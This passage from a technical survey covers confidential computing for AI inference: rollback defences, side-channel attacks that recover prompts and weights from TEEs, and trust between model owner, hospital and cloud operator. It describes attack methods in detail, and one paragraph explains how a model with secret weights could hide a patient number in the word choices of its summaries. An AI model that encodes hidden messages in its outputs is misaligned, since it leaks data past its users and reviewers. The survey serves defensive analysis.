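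*No Forking Way* (2023) presents CloneBuster, a defence that lets enclaves look for their own clones. Each copy repeatedly fills the same part of the processor's cache and checks whether another program has displaced its data. CloneBuster scored up to 0.99 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed clones and false alarms, and it added about 800 lines of trusted code. It detects only clones on the same machine, which is enough for SGX but not for confidential VMs that receive their keys over a network.

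### Records on other machines

ROTE replaces the local counter with a group of SGX machines that remember one another's counters. When an enclave updates its state, its machine sends the new counter value to the others and waits for enough of them to confirm it. After a restart, it asks them for the value again. To tolerate *f* compromised machines and *u* that do not respond, the group needs

*n* = *f* + 2*u* + 1

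machines, or four if *f* and *u* are both 1. Updates took only 1 to 2 milliseconds on a local network but hundreds of milliseconds between distant sites. Matetic and colleagues show that an attacker can break the guarantee only by resetting the whole group to its initial state. If the operator owns every machine in the group, that is less reassuring, and someone trustworthy has to set up the group in the first place.

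Nimble is a rollback-detection service that a cloud provider could offer to its customers. It stores a ledger, a list to which programs can only add entries, on ordinary untrusted storage. Small programs called endorsers run in separate TEEs and keep the latest entry of each ledger in memory. A service that has just restarted checks its state as follows:

1. It sends Nimble a new random number.
2. Untrusted software fetches the latest ledger entry and passes the random number to the endorsers.
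3. Each endorser signs the number together with the latest entry it knows and that entry's position.
4. The service accepts the entry only if a majority of the endorsers have signed the same answer.

The random number prevents the host from reusing an old answer. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one endorser, so at least one signer must have a record of the latest confirmed entry. Each new entry must also include its position, so two clones cannot both add entry 11. A service that records every query in the ledger before answering it can therefore enforce a single limit across all its copies. Large files can stay in ordinary storage, with only their hashes in the ledger.

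With fast in-memory storage, Nimble handled about 50,000 requests a second, 90 per cent of them within 3.2 milliseconds. With Microsoft's replicated Azure Table storage, it handled about 2,600 writes a second at 30 to 40 milliseconds each, with occasional delays of up to two seconds. These delays would be acceptable for an AI service whose answers take several seconds. Adapting existing software takes more effort. Angel and colleagues spent three person-months adapting the Hadoop file system. Their version recorded its state only once every 100 operations, which left a gap of tens of milliseconds that an attacker could exploit.

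Nimble has about 2,300 lines of trusted code, compared with 55,500 in CCF, a Microsoft system that runs a complete replication protocol inside TEEs. Angel and colleagues proved the safety of Nimble's core protocol with a proof checker. The proof assumes that the endorsers' TEEs work and does not cover physical attacks. An operator who can forge attestation reports could pass off fake programs as endorsers.

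Rollbaccine protects unmodified software in confidential VMs by copying disk writes to other machines. Chu and colleagues distinguish a malicious employee, who can compromise a limited number of machines, from a malicious provider, which controls all of them. The VM can recover its latest data from a backup if the attacker is an employee, but can only detect the attack and stop if it is the provider. Using several cloud providers would help because no single one would control every copy.

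Rollbaccine slowed most tests by no more than 19 per cent, but a simulated mail server that constantly forced data to disk lost 71 per cent of its throughput. The software it protects must also save its data at the right time. If a service answers a query before saving the new query count to disk, an attacker can crash it before the save and get a query that is never counted, without restoring an old file.

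### Records kept by the clients

Clients can also keep the record themselves. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) presents a protocol called LCM, in which each client stores a small, fixed amount of information about the history it has seen. LCM does not prevent the host from sending two hospital departments to different copies, but the host must then keep the departments apart forever to avoid detection. If it later sends both to the same copy, their histories conflict and one of them detects the attack. This property is called fork-linearizability.

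LCM also tells a client when other clients have seen its update. Once a majority have seen it, the host can no longer hide that update from most of them. An SGX key-value store (a simple database) ran with LCM at 72 to 98 per cent of its speed without it.

LCM assumes that all its clients are honest and trust one another. That may be reasonable for departments of one hospital that share an agent's memory. It doesn't work for query limits, because a customer trying to copy the model benefits from a rollback and has no reason to report it. The AI company needs a record that neither the customer nor the operator controls.

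| Remedy | Additional trust | Effect on availability |
|---|---|---|
| SGX counters | The counter's memory chip and Intel's counter service | A badly timed crash can lock the program out permanently |
| Memoir | The machine's TPM | The program recovers from crashes but is tied to one machine |
| ROTE | The other machines' processors and whoever sets up the group | Updates stop if too many machines are unreachable |
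| Nimble | The endorsers' TEEs and code | Losing most endorsers at once forces a choice between stopping and giving up the guarantee |
| Rollbaccine | The backup machines' TEEs and replication code | The VM recovers if enough backups survive, and otherwise stops |
| LCM | All the other clients | The service keeps running, but confirmation waits for other clients |

Planned maintenance also interrupts Nimble. Replacing its endorsers took 7.14 seconds with one million ledgers, and the service could not process requests during that time.

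Administrators sometimes need to restore old state, for example after a faulty update or a corrupted file. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025) point out in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* that earlier defences block these repairs because they treat every rollback as an attack. Their system, Rebound, allows rollbacks that a policy authorises and makes them auditable. The hospital could use such a policy to restore an earlier version of an agent's damaged memory without resetting the count of privacy queries, although anyone who can change the policy could still reset the count.

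## What running a model reveals through timing, memory access and message size

A hostile host can learn about the hospital's records by observing which memory the VM uses, how long each step takes and how large the messages are. It doesn't need to restart the VM or give it false answers. These are called side channels because the information leaks through the program's behaviour instead of the data itself. The memory stays encrypted, and attestation still succeeds because the program is running exactly as the AI company intended.

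### Leakage as a function

Let *x* be a secret input, such as a patient's record, and let *r* be the random choices that the program makes. The leakage *L*(*x*, *r*) is everything the adversary observes while the program processes *x*. A program is data-oblivious if, for any two inputs *x* and *x*′ with the same public properties,

*L*(*x*, *r*) ≈ *L*(*x*′, *r*)

where ≈ means that no practical test can tell the two distributions of observations apart. The public properties usually include the length of the input. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OTRO*, apply this standard to memory: any two sequences with the same number of lookups must produce indistinguishable traces.

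Whether a program is data-oblivious depends on what the adversary can observe. A host that sees only which memory pages a program accesses can't distinguish between two table entries on the same page, but a host that sees accesses to smaller units of memory can. A program can also have a fixed pattern of memory accesses and still take longer on some inputs than on others. A claim that software is data-oblivious is therefore incomplete unless it lists the observations it covers.

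### What the host can observe

The host manages the machine's memory, and it can use this power to record how a VM uses its pages. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), who built the TDXRay tool, exploit a TDX function that temporarily blocks a VM's private pages:

1. The host blocks the pages it wants to monitor and lets the VM run.
2. When the VM uses a blocked page, the processor stops the VM and reports the page's address to the host.
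3. The host records the address, unblocks the page and resumes the VM.
4. When the VM uses another monitored page, the host blocks the previous one again.

This produces an exact, ordered list of the 4-kilobyte pages the VM used. Intel provides the function for tasks such as swapping pages to disk and migrating VMs. Customers cannot turn it off, even for a VM that needs neither.

The VM and the host also share caches, so the host can detect which individual 64-byte lines the VM accesses. The host cannot read the VM's lines, but a failed attempt to read one takes measurably longer if the VM has recently used it. Hornetz and colleagues also found a method that needs no timer. In a standard test on an old version of the AES cipher, this method revealed part of the key's first byte in all 1,000 attempts, taking 89 milliseconds on average.

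| Observation | What it reveals | Main limit for the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Page accesses | Which 4 KB page the VM uses, and in what order | Each recorded access interrupts the VM |
| Cache contents | Which 64-byte line the VM has used | Other activity can displace the line before the host checks |
| Ciphertext changes | Whether a block of memory has changed or returned to an earlier value | TDX and AMD's ciphertext hiding block software from reading the ciphertext |
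| Disk reads and memory requests | Which part of the disk the VM loads, and when it needs more memory | The contents may be encrypted |
| Transfers to the GPU | The size and timing of messages | The contents are encrypted |
| Network packets | The size and timing of each message | The contents are encrypted |

A host can combine these observations with single-stepping, or interrupting a VM after every instruction. Intel added a defence against this to TDX, but *TDXploit* predicts how the defence will behave and single-steps a VM with more than 99.99 per cent accuracy. Hornetz and colleagues put the delay at about 3.7 milliseconds per step, so a million instructions would take about an hour. Single-stepping is therefore more useful against a short cryptographic routine than against a whole model. Intel has announced plans to fix the flaw.

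### The embedding table

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each one a number. It then uses that number to look up a row in an embedding table, which holds the values that the model computes with. Suppose each row contains 4,096 two-byte values. It then occupies

4,096 × 2 = 8,192 bytes

or exactly two 4 KB pages. If the model runs on a CPU and the rows start at page boundaries, every token has two pages of its own. A host that knows where the table is can read the patient's record from the page trace, token by token. Even if the rows start in the middle of a page, each one completely fills a page that no other row uses, so the trace still identifies the token. With 128,000 possible tokens, one lookup reveals log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits, which is enough to identify any token.

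The simplest oblivious version reads the whole table for each token and keeps only the row it needs. That hides the choice, but it reads

128,000 × 8,192 bytes ≈ 1.05 GB

per token. At a memory speed of 300 gigabytes a second, this takes about 3.5 milliseconds per token, or seven seconds for a 2,000-token record. The program must also select the row without a branch or an address that depends on the token.

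On the AI company's server, the embedding table would normally be in the GPU's memory. Lee and colleagues treat memory accesses inside a confidential GPU as hidden from the host, so a page trace would not show lookups in the table. The trace would still show what the VM does on the CPU before it sends the tokens to the GPU.

### Operations that depend on the input

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is dense matrix multiplication, which uses every weight in a matrix. The program reads the same weights in the same order for every prompt of a given length, so a page or cache trace reveals little about the words in the prompt. Other operations take different paths for different inputs.

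| Operation | What varies | What an observer might learn |
|---|---|---|
| Token and embedding lookups | The table entry | The text itself |
| Decision trees | The branch taken after each test | Which range a patient's measurement falls in |
| Expert routing | Which of the model's subnetworks process a token | The token or the subject |
| Skipping inactive neurons | Which weights the program reads | The text itself |
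| Early stopping | The number of layers or steps | How difficult the input was |
| Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts tokens for a large one to check | How many drafted tokens the large model accepts | How predictable the answer is |
| Caches shared between customers | Whether an earlier prompt began in the same way | Another customer's prompt |
| Generating the answer | The number of tokens | The language or category of the answer |

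In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors* (2016), Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues laid much of the groundwork for this field. They designed data-oblivious versions of five methods, including neural networks and decision trees, so that several organisations could train models on pooled data inside SGX without leaking it through memory accesses. They reported overheads several orders of magnitude below those of cryptographic alternatives.

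Making a model's memory accesses oblivious, so that they don't depend on the input, adds much more computation for some methods than for others. A decision tree with 10 levels of tests normally performs 10 tests for each patient, while an oblivious version that evaluates every test performs 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023. A dense matrix product already reads every element, so making it oblivious adds almost no computation.

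A fixed access pattern does not prevent physical leaks. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) recovers output tokens from the electromagnetic emissions of a CPU. The strongest signal came from the matrix products in the model's last layer. The attack has not been adapted to GPUs, where higher clock speeds and parallel work may make it harder.

### Prompts recovered from confidential VMs

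The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually runs on the CPU even when the model runs on a GPU. It looks up pieces of text in a table whose layout stays the same until the program restarts. Hornetz and colleagues used TDXRay to follow these lookups in llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models, inside an unmodified TDX VM.

The researchers first had to find the table, which for Llama 3.2 held 128,256 tokens spread over 2,175 memory pages. They sent prompts that repeated a known token and looked for pages whose use rose in proportion to the number of repetitions. This took about six hours and had to be done once per run of the program. After that, they needed to observe a victim's prompt only once.

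The researchers tested the attack on 500 one-sentence questions and used another language model to clean up the recovered text. It was on average 91.5 per cent similar to the original for Llama 3.2 and 94.2 per cent for Gemma 3, and more than half of the prompts were recovered perfectly. In a test on 500 invented personal profiles, the attack recovered the US Social Security number from 90.8 per cent of them with Llama and 99.8 per cent with Gemma. Similar identifiers would appear in the hospital's records.

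The test VM had one processor core and ran small models on the CPU. A server that tokenizes many prompts at once would probably produce noisier traces. The attacker also has to send prompts to the service to find the table, so strict access control would help unless the operator can pose as a customer. But the attack needs only the model's vocabulary, not its weights, and companies often build private models on public ones with published vocabularies.

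Making inference more efficient can create another leak. For any token, many of a model's neurons output zero, so some inference software saves time by not reading their weights. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on one such program, PowerInfer, running models on the CPU in a TDX VM. The host used disk reads to learn where the VM had put each neuron's weights in memory, then used page accesses to learn which neurons were active for each token.

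To recover the text, the researchers ran their own copy of the model, which ranked the likely next tokens. They tried these in order and chose the first one that activated the same neurons. Monitoring 100 neurons was enough to recover prompts and answers with BLEU scores above 0.95 (BLEU measures overlap between two texts, and 1 is a perfect match). Monitoring slowed the model by 3.7 to 7.2 per cent, which a customer might not notice.

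Unlike TDXRay, this attack requires no access to the service, but it does require a copy of the weights. Keeping the AI company's weights secret would therefore protect the hospital from it. A private adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a public model, did not stop the attack. It only raised the number of neurons that had to be monitored from 100 to 400.

Mixture-of-experts models skip weights on a larger scale, because they send each token to only a few of their subnetworks, called experts. A layer that chooses 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible combinations, so each choice could carry up to roughly 40 bits of information. Identifying a token takes only 17 bits, although real choices are far from evenly spread and therefore carry less than the maximum. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites MoEcho, a 2025 attack that uses side channels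 in these models to compromise users' privacy.

### Attacks on the weights

Side channels can also expose the AI company's weights. HyperTheft, which Yuan, Liu and colleagues presented in 2024, reconstructs weights by observing how ciphertext in memory changes while a TEE runs a neural network. The attack works because deterministic memory encryption produces the same ciphertext whenever the same data is written to the same address. The attacker must be able to read that ciphertext, and would need an interposer to do so on processors that hide it from the hypervisor.

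*Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (2025) recovers weights from an SGX enclave by observing page accesses. Activation functions are the simple calculations that a neural network applies between its matrix products. Some implementations use different code or data for different values, so even a network made mostly of dense products can leak information. According to the paper, recovering a full set of weights through software side channels has received less attention than other forms of model theft because the individual leaks are small and hard to exploit.

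### What packet sizes reveal

Encryption hides the text of an answer but not its length. For the usual encrypted web connection, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation

size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + *C*

where *C* is a small constant. Many services stream an answer, sending each token as soon as the model generates it. If *C* is 50 bytes, packets of 54, 55 and 53 bytes contain tokens of four, five and three characters. Earlier researchers trained a language model to reconstruct plausible answers from such sequences.

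Whisper Leak infers the topic of a prompt from the size and timing of encrypted packets. McDonald and Bar Or, at Microsoft, recorded traffic from 28 commercial models and trained classifiers on it. They asked 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, up to 100 times each, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. For 17 of the models, the classifiers scored above 98 per cent on a measure that combines false alarms and missed targets. Amazon's Nova models were the most resistant, at 71.2 to 77.5 per cent.

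McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case where only one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic. For 17 models, they projected that an observer could find 5 to 20 per cent of these conversations with no false alarms. The test set is too small to support that projection. Even if the classifier had raised no false alarms on the 11,716 unrelated questions, the true rate could be as high as about one in 3,900, at the 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an observer would get two or three false alarms for every conversation about the topic.

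The tests did not use a TEE, but a TEE would not change the result, because the packets still have to leave the VM. The operator and the hospital's internet provider can see them. An observer could train a classifier on summaries of invented records and use it to look for a particular diagnosis.

### Flaws that leak the data itself

Careful programming can prevent leaks from a program's behaviour, but it can't fix a processor that exposes the data directly. In November 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published *SKYFALL*, an attack on AMD processors. To save time, these processors predict where data is in the cache from a short hash of its address, and check the full address afterwards. Two addresses can have the same hash, so the processor may briefly use the wrong data.

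Earlier attacks exploited this with the virtual addresses that programs use. The SKYFALL researchers found that the processor also computes such hashes for physical addresses, including those of protected data. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains how a hypervisor can use this against a confidential VM. The hypervisor makes the VM fail to start after the processor has loaded part of the VM's saved state into the cache. The processor then skips its usual cleanup, and the hypervisor reads the leftover data through small differences in timing.

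The researchers recovered register values and a disk-encryption key from a test VM. To get the key, they changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. They say a real attacker could instead single-step the VM to that point. A key stolen this way could expose the AI company's stored weights. AMD dated its microcode fix 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers updated firmware in November.

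Intel processors have had a similar problem. *TELESCOPE* describes an attacker who monitors a TDX VM from the other half of the same processor core, using counters that record how many operations the core has executed. These counters include operations that the processor starts speculatively and then discards, and the attacker can use them to read the VM's memory at 52.6 bits a second. At that rate, reading a 256-bit key takes about five seconds once the attacker has found it, while reading 100 gigabytes of weights would take about 480 years.

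### What researchers have tested on confidential GPUs

The attacks on TDX, SGX and AMD's processors all took place on the CPU. Running the model on a confidential GPU would hinder SparSEEty more than TDXRay, because the host would not see the model's page accesses, while the tokenization that TDXRay observes usually still happens on the CPU.

The leaks that Gu and colleagues found on a real H100 did not expose any prompts. They note that encrypting the memory and PCIe buses makes older attacks on model designs harder. They also list electromagnetic and cache attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, most of which require the attacker to already have direct access to the victim's GPU. An intruder who had broken into the VM on the AI company's server would have that access.

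*SparLeak* (2026) uses GPU components shared by the attacker and the victim to infer properties of a prompt and recover tokens. It exploits sparse attention, in which a model reads only the earlier tokens that seem most relevant. A neighbour cannot mount this attack on a customer whose VM has a GPU to itself.

In May 2026, *When Agents Handle Secrets* reported that nobody had systematically studied leaks from attention, the KV cache or speculative decoding in TEEs. The lack of a published attack on these parts of inference on a confidential GPU is therefore weak evidence that they are safe.

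### Defences and their costs

**Padding and batching.** McDonald and Bar Or tested random padding, sending several tokens together, and adding fake packets. Each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it. The hospital can go further because nobody needs to watch a summary appear word by word. The server could wait until the summary is complete and pad it to 4,096 bytes. This would roughly double the size of a 500-token summary, which contains about 2,000 bytes of text, but the message would still be very small. The main drawback is the wait, about 10 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The waiting time would still reveal the summary's approximate length unless the server also sent its answers at fixed times.

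Random delays are less effective if the attacker can repeat a measurement and average the results. Averaging 100 independent measurements reduces the uncertainty from a random variation of 10 milliseconds to 1 millisecond. They are more effective for events that happen only once, such as processing a single record.

**Oblivious lookups.** Intel leaves it to software to prevent the leak that TDXRay exploits. Hornetz and colleagues tried replacing the tokenizer's table with a data-oblivious one. Lookups became 52 to 369 times slower but still took only microseconds each. For short prompts, running the model would still take most of the time.

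Lee and colleagues compared complete tokenizers that use oblivious RAM (ORAM), a technique that hides which item a program reads.

| Tokenizer design | Time compared with an ordinary tokenizer |
|---|---|
| Tree-based ORAM | 19.3 times |
| Square-root ORAM, without reshuffling | 3.6 times |
| Square-root ORAM, with reshuffling | 114.1 times |
| Tokenizer moved to the GPU | 631.7 times |

Tree-based ORAM increased the wait for the first token of an answer by a factor of 3.1 on average. Square-root ORAM stores *N* items and √*N* dummy items in a secret random order. It keeps a small list of items it has already read and scans the whole list at every lookup. If the item is not on the list, the program fetches it from the shuffled table. If it is on the list, the program fetches an unused dummy, so the host sees a fetch from a new random place either way. After √*N* lookups, the program has to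 reshuffle everything. Llama 3.1's tokenizer has about 408,000 entries, so storing each one separately would force a reshuffle every 639 lookups.

Their own system, OTRO, avoids most of this delay because the tables never change. It keeps several copies of the table in different random orders, and reshuffles used copies in the background while others serve lookups. It also splits a long prompt into chunks, so that the GPU can process one chunk while the CPU tokenizes the next. In a TDX VM with an H100, three of the four models tested answered as quickly as with an ordinary tokenizer at realistic prompt lengths. OTRO needs extra memory for the copies and extra processor time for the reshuffling.

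OTRO still reveals the length of the prompt. The host may also learn the lengths of individual words, because the step that joins pieces of a word is not fully oblivious. OTRO adds dummy accesses to round up the number of lookups, so the host can't learn anything about the content from the exact count.

**Detection and hardware changes.** Monitoring with TDXRay causes extra page faults and cache misses, which software inside the VM could count. Finding the token table made inference about 10 times slower, so an alarm might catch the attacker at that stage. SparSEEty's slowdown of a few per cent would be much harder to distinguish from normal variation. Hornetz and colleagues recommend that Intel let customers lock a VM's page mappings for its lifetime. They also propose that the cache treat lines with different encryption keys as separate. This would remove the conflicts that reveal the VM's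 cache use, but it would require new processors.

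## Model owner, data owner and operator as adversaries of one another

Most of the attacks described so far came from the operator, but the hospital and the AI company also have reasons to distrust each other. Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Anthropic assume that each of the three parties treats the other two as threat actors. The table applies this assumption to the AI company's rented server.

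| | AI company (model owner) | Hospital (data owner) | Cloud operator (service provider) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns | The weights, the model's design and perhaps some of the code | The records and the summaries | The servers, network and storage |
| Wants hidden | Weights and design, from both others | Records and summaries, from both others | Nothing in the VM, but wants to prove that it cannot look inside |
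| Can do to the others | Write or approve code that copies records | Send chosen inputs to copy the model, or exploit bugs in the server | Observe the VM, give it false input, restart it from old data or stop it |
| Must check | That only the approved program receives the model key | What the program does with records, and that the VM is running that program | That the program does not leak its customers' data, if it promises them confidentiality |

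Real services can involve more parties. Cohere lists four: the infrastructure provider, the supplier of the serving software, the model provider and Cohere itself as the service's operator. It aims to prevent any of them from reading prompts or answers.

A service may also protect only the model. If the hospital buys summaries through the cloud operator's own inference service, its encrypted connection may end at the operator, which decrypts the records and passes them to the TEE. The operator can then read every record, although it can't see the weights, and the AI company can't see the records. The hospital therefore needs to find out where its encrypted connection ends.

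### Inspectable code around secret weights

The hospital wants to know what the program does with its records. The AI company wants to hide its weights, and possibly the model's architecture (the order and layout of its calculations) and the software that makes it run fast. The mutual attestation that Red Hat recommends doesn't resolve this conflict, because a hash doesn't reveal what a secret program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that a data owner who cannot audit the program has to trust the model owner.

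The proposed solution is to keep the secrets out of the program by putting only a generic loader in the TEE image. The loader decrypts the weights, accepts an input, runs the model and returns the output. Anyone may read the loader, and the AI company's secrets arrive later as encrypted data. The same loader can run many models, so it should rarely need to change. The hospital can also ask for a hash of the weights, which lets it check whether it is getting the same model each time without seeing the model itself.

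Under a "shared-source" arrangement, only the AI company and the operator can read the loader's source code, so the hospital cannot check it. Open source lets all three check it. The parties that did not build the image must also confirm that it matches the source, by rebuilding it or analysing the finished binary.

This solution works as long as the secret part is data. The AI company can describe an architecture made of standard operations in a file that the loader interprets. But if the company's advantage is new GPU code, the loader has to run secret code, and the hospital can no longer see from the public source everything that happens to its records. Model files that carry their own Python code, as in the vLLM flaws, can create the same problem by accident.

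### An auditor both sides accept

An auditor could read the secret code under a confidentiality agreement, then publish its hash and a statement of what the code does with records. The hospital's client would then accept only code with that hash. For the most dangerous models, RAND asks for audited and signed code in the TEE, although it is concerned that the code might leak the weights rather than the records.

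The auditor becomes another party to trust, usually one that the AI company pays, and has to repeat the work for every release. Some audits also cover a company's controls over a period of time, which can support trust in the company but doesn't show customers what a particular program does. For example, Apple (2026) published an assurance report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young on the controls over the system that provisions its Private Cloud Compute service, covering May 2025 to April 2026.

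### A sandbox for secret code

In *Ryoan* (2016), Hunt, Zhu and colleagues describe a way to run secret code that neither the data owner, such as a hospital, nor an auditor has read. They run the code, called a module, in a public sandbox inside an SGX enclave. Attestation covers the sandbox, which checks the module's signature and rejects machine code that could escape the sandbox. The data owner has to trust SGX and the sandbox but not the module.

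A request goes through four stages:

1. The module loads its model and reference data. It can still use the network and the disk.
2. The sandbox gives it one complete request. From then on, the module cannot make any system calls, and can write files only to the enclave's memory.
3. The module produces its answer. The sandbox pads or cuts the answer to a length that depends only on the length of the input, and encrypts it.
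4. The sandbox destroys the module or resets it to its state before the request.

The reset stops the module from remembering one patient's record and leaking it while it processes another's.

Modules from several companies can process one request. In the paper's example, the genetics company 23andMe passes a customer's data to an Amazon machine-learning module. The sandbox labels the data with the names of everyone whose secrets it may contain, and a module can remove only its own company's label. Amazon's module therefore cannot release the customer's data or 23andMe's trade secrets. The modules may not be connected in a loop, because a module could then receive the same input twice.

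Ryoan, as it stands, would not suit the hospital's model, because everything a module needs must fit in the enclave's memory and SGX has no GPU support. Omega, a system for AI agents by Bodea and colleagues, applies a similar idea to a confidential VM with an H100. Each agent runs at a low hardware privilege level and can reach the network and storage only through a trusted layer. However, the evaluated prototype did not yet have this hardware separation, so the most important barrier between agents and the trusted layer remains untested.

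### What confined code can still reveal

A sandbox has to let answers out, and secret code can leak data through them if it is malicious. A nine-digit patient number takes about 30 bits to leak, because there are a billion such numbers and log₂ 10⁹ ≈ 30.

The code can leak data to the operator through the timing of its answers. Even if the sandbox rounds every processing time up to one of eight allowed values, the code can still signal log₂ 8 = 3 bits per request. If the hospital submits 10 records for the same patient, the code could use the date on each record to decide which part of a number to send, and leak all of it. Making every request take the same time would close this channel, but every request would then be as slow as the slowest. Hunt and colleagues left fixed processing times to future work.

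Random numbers make the leak worse because the code can use them to leak different bits each time it processes the same record, eventually revealing all of it. Without random numbers, the code leaks the same three bits every time. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a sandbox for them would have to control the source of the random numbers.

The model can also leak data through the wording of its summary. If it can choose between two equally good words in 30 places, its choices can encode the patient number, and a reader would probably not notice. The summary goes only to the hospital, so the hidden message does no harm until the summary leaves the hospital, for example to an insurer or back to the AI company in a complaint about quality. A public loader doesn't prevent the encoding, because the secret weights determine the wording. The AI company would have to deliberately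 train the model to do this, which may be unlikely. A hospital that worries about it should protect the summaries as carefully as the records, even after removing patients' names.

### Copying a model through permitted questions

The AI company's secrets can also escape through answers. Ryoan makes no attempt to stop a party's own code from revealing that party's secrets. A simple model shows why isolation does not help. Suppose the AI company also sells a risk score based on 20 measurements:

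score = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₀*x*₂₀

A customer first sends a record in which every measurement is zero, and the answer is *b*. The customer then sets one measurement at a time to 1 and subtracts *b* from each answer. After 21 permitted questions, the customer knows every weight exactly.

Language models are far harder to copy, but a service that returns more than text gives away more of the model. To choose a token, a model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary:

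*z* = *Wh*

Here *h* is a list of *d* numbers that depends on the text so far, and *W* is a fixed matrix with one row per token. If the service returns the full list of scores *z* each time, all these score lists lie in the same *d*-dimensional space. A customer with slightly more than *d* sufficiently varied score lists can therefore work out *d*, which is part of the secret architecture, and determine *W* up to an unknown *d*-by-*d* matrix. For *d* = 4,096, that takes about 4,100 score lists. Returning only text prevents this calculation, but a customer can still use the text to train an imitation.

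Training data can leak in the same way. If the AI company trained its model on another hospital's records, the model may have memorised some passages and could repeat them in an answer. The TEE would encrypt and deliver that answer like any other. The other hospital is also a data owner, but it takes no part in attestation and cannot check who is using the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list defences against extraction from a deployed model as one of the model owner's requirements. Companies can look for suspicious series of questions, but here the AI company can't read the prompts, so the detector has to run inside the TEE. The hospital then needs to know what the detector reports to the AI company. A cap on the number of questions is simpler, if the host can't reset the count by restoring old data.

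### Collusion between two parties

The hospital's records are most at risk when the AI company and the operator collude. Defences against side channels normally assume that the program is written to protect its secrets, but colluding code would use the same channels to send them. Code that reads one of 4,096 memory pages, for example, sends log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits to a host that records page accesses. Hunt and colleagues designed Ryoan to defend against this collusion. It blocks signals sent through system calls and message sizes, but its threat model excludes hardware channels. The hospital's best protection is code that it can inspect, because a reviewer could notice memory accesses with no useful purpose.

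If the hospital and the operator collude against the AI company, the hospital can send any input while the operator watches the hardware, which could help with side-channel attacks on the weights. The AI company should therefore keep the query count and the model key out of the operator's control.

The operator has no secrets in the VM for the AI company or the hospital to steal, and ordinary VM isolation still protects the host and other tenants from them. However, the operator can no longer see whether its customers are using the machine for something its terms forbid.

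### One company in two roles

The model owner and the operator are often the same company. When Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, the service ran only on Apple chips in Apple's infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers*. Apple therefore wrote the software, ran the machines and designed the processors that were supposed to block its own access.

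The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* argues that this arrangement helps protect both the model weights and users' questions. If the weights are readable only inside the boundary that protects the questions, a thief has to break the same protections to get either. The post also says the provider cannot read the questions and a subpoena cannot compel it to hand them over.

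The argument is convincing for intruders and most employees. It is weaker for the company as a whole, which can change the code, approve the new measurement and enter its own server rooms without anyone else's help. A legal order could also require the company to change its software, which would expose later questions even if earlier ones remained safe. Customers need a way to notice these changes, such as a public log of approved images.

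The hospital could also be the operator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic mention AI companies that install models on a customer's premises without sharing the weights. The records then never leave the hospital, but the protection of the weights depends entirely on hardware in the hospital's building. Anyone there with access to the server could fit an interposer, so this arrangement suits a model that would take more effort to steal than it is worth.

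### Who three designs distrust

| Design | Parties it distrusts | Parties it still relies on, besides Intel and NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design | Each of the three parties distrusts the other two | The provider, to keep the attestation keys safe, and whoever audits the loader |
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | Apple's and Google's staff, and everyone else | Apple for software releases, and Google for a security chip |
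| Manifold Labs' decentralised network | Server owners, host software, validators and the network | Manifold Labs |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a design, not a running service, in which the attacker may control every machine, storage system and network outside the TEE. But they expect the service provider to guarantee that nobody has stolen the keys behind attestation, so one of the distrusted parties vouches for part of the hardware.

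Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* (June 2026) announced that the service would run in another company's data centres for the first time, on Google Cloud with NVIDIA GPUs. The service's rules did not change, including the ban on privileged access to running machines and the requirement of "non-targetability", which means that an attacker should not be able to single out one user. Neowin's *Apple is expanding Private Cloud Compute beyond its own data centers* (2026) says the aim is to prevent anyone, including Apple, from accessing requests.

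Google is therefore an operator that should not see users' data, but it also has a part in nearly every other role except that of the user. InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) reports that Google's Titan chip anchors the root of trust, alongside Intel TDX and NVIDIA's confidential mode. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) write in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Apple and Google built the serving platform together, and NVIDIA says that they also built the models together.

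flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, objects that Apple keeps the signing key and that outsiders cannot rebuild the software to confirm that it matches the published source. If that is correct, users are protected from Apple's administrators but still have to trust Apple's release process.

*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel® TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes a decentralised network on which anonymous owners rent out GPU servers. The engineers at Manifold Labs and Intel who designed it assume that an owner has full physical control of the server and may collude with other owners. They also assume that TDX works correctly. These assumptions are hard to reconcile, because Intel excludes live attacks on the memory bus from TDX's threat model, and an owner with physical control could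 attempt them.

The paper's lists of trusted and untrusted parties do not mention Manifold Labs, although the company builds the VM images, runs the service that releases the disk keys and operates the Kubernetes software that assigns work. Independent "validators" request a new attestation report from each server about every 72 minutes, but they have no credentials for Intel's checking service and must forward the reports to Manifold's key service. The paper leaves independent checks by customers to future work, so for now customers in practice trust Manifold instead of a large cloud operator.

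Kubernetes administrators are a particular concern because they may be able to enter a confidential VM. *EnclaveX* addresses this by releasing keys only to an attested application, not to the whole VM, and by disabling memory dumps.

### Agents that send data outside

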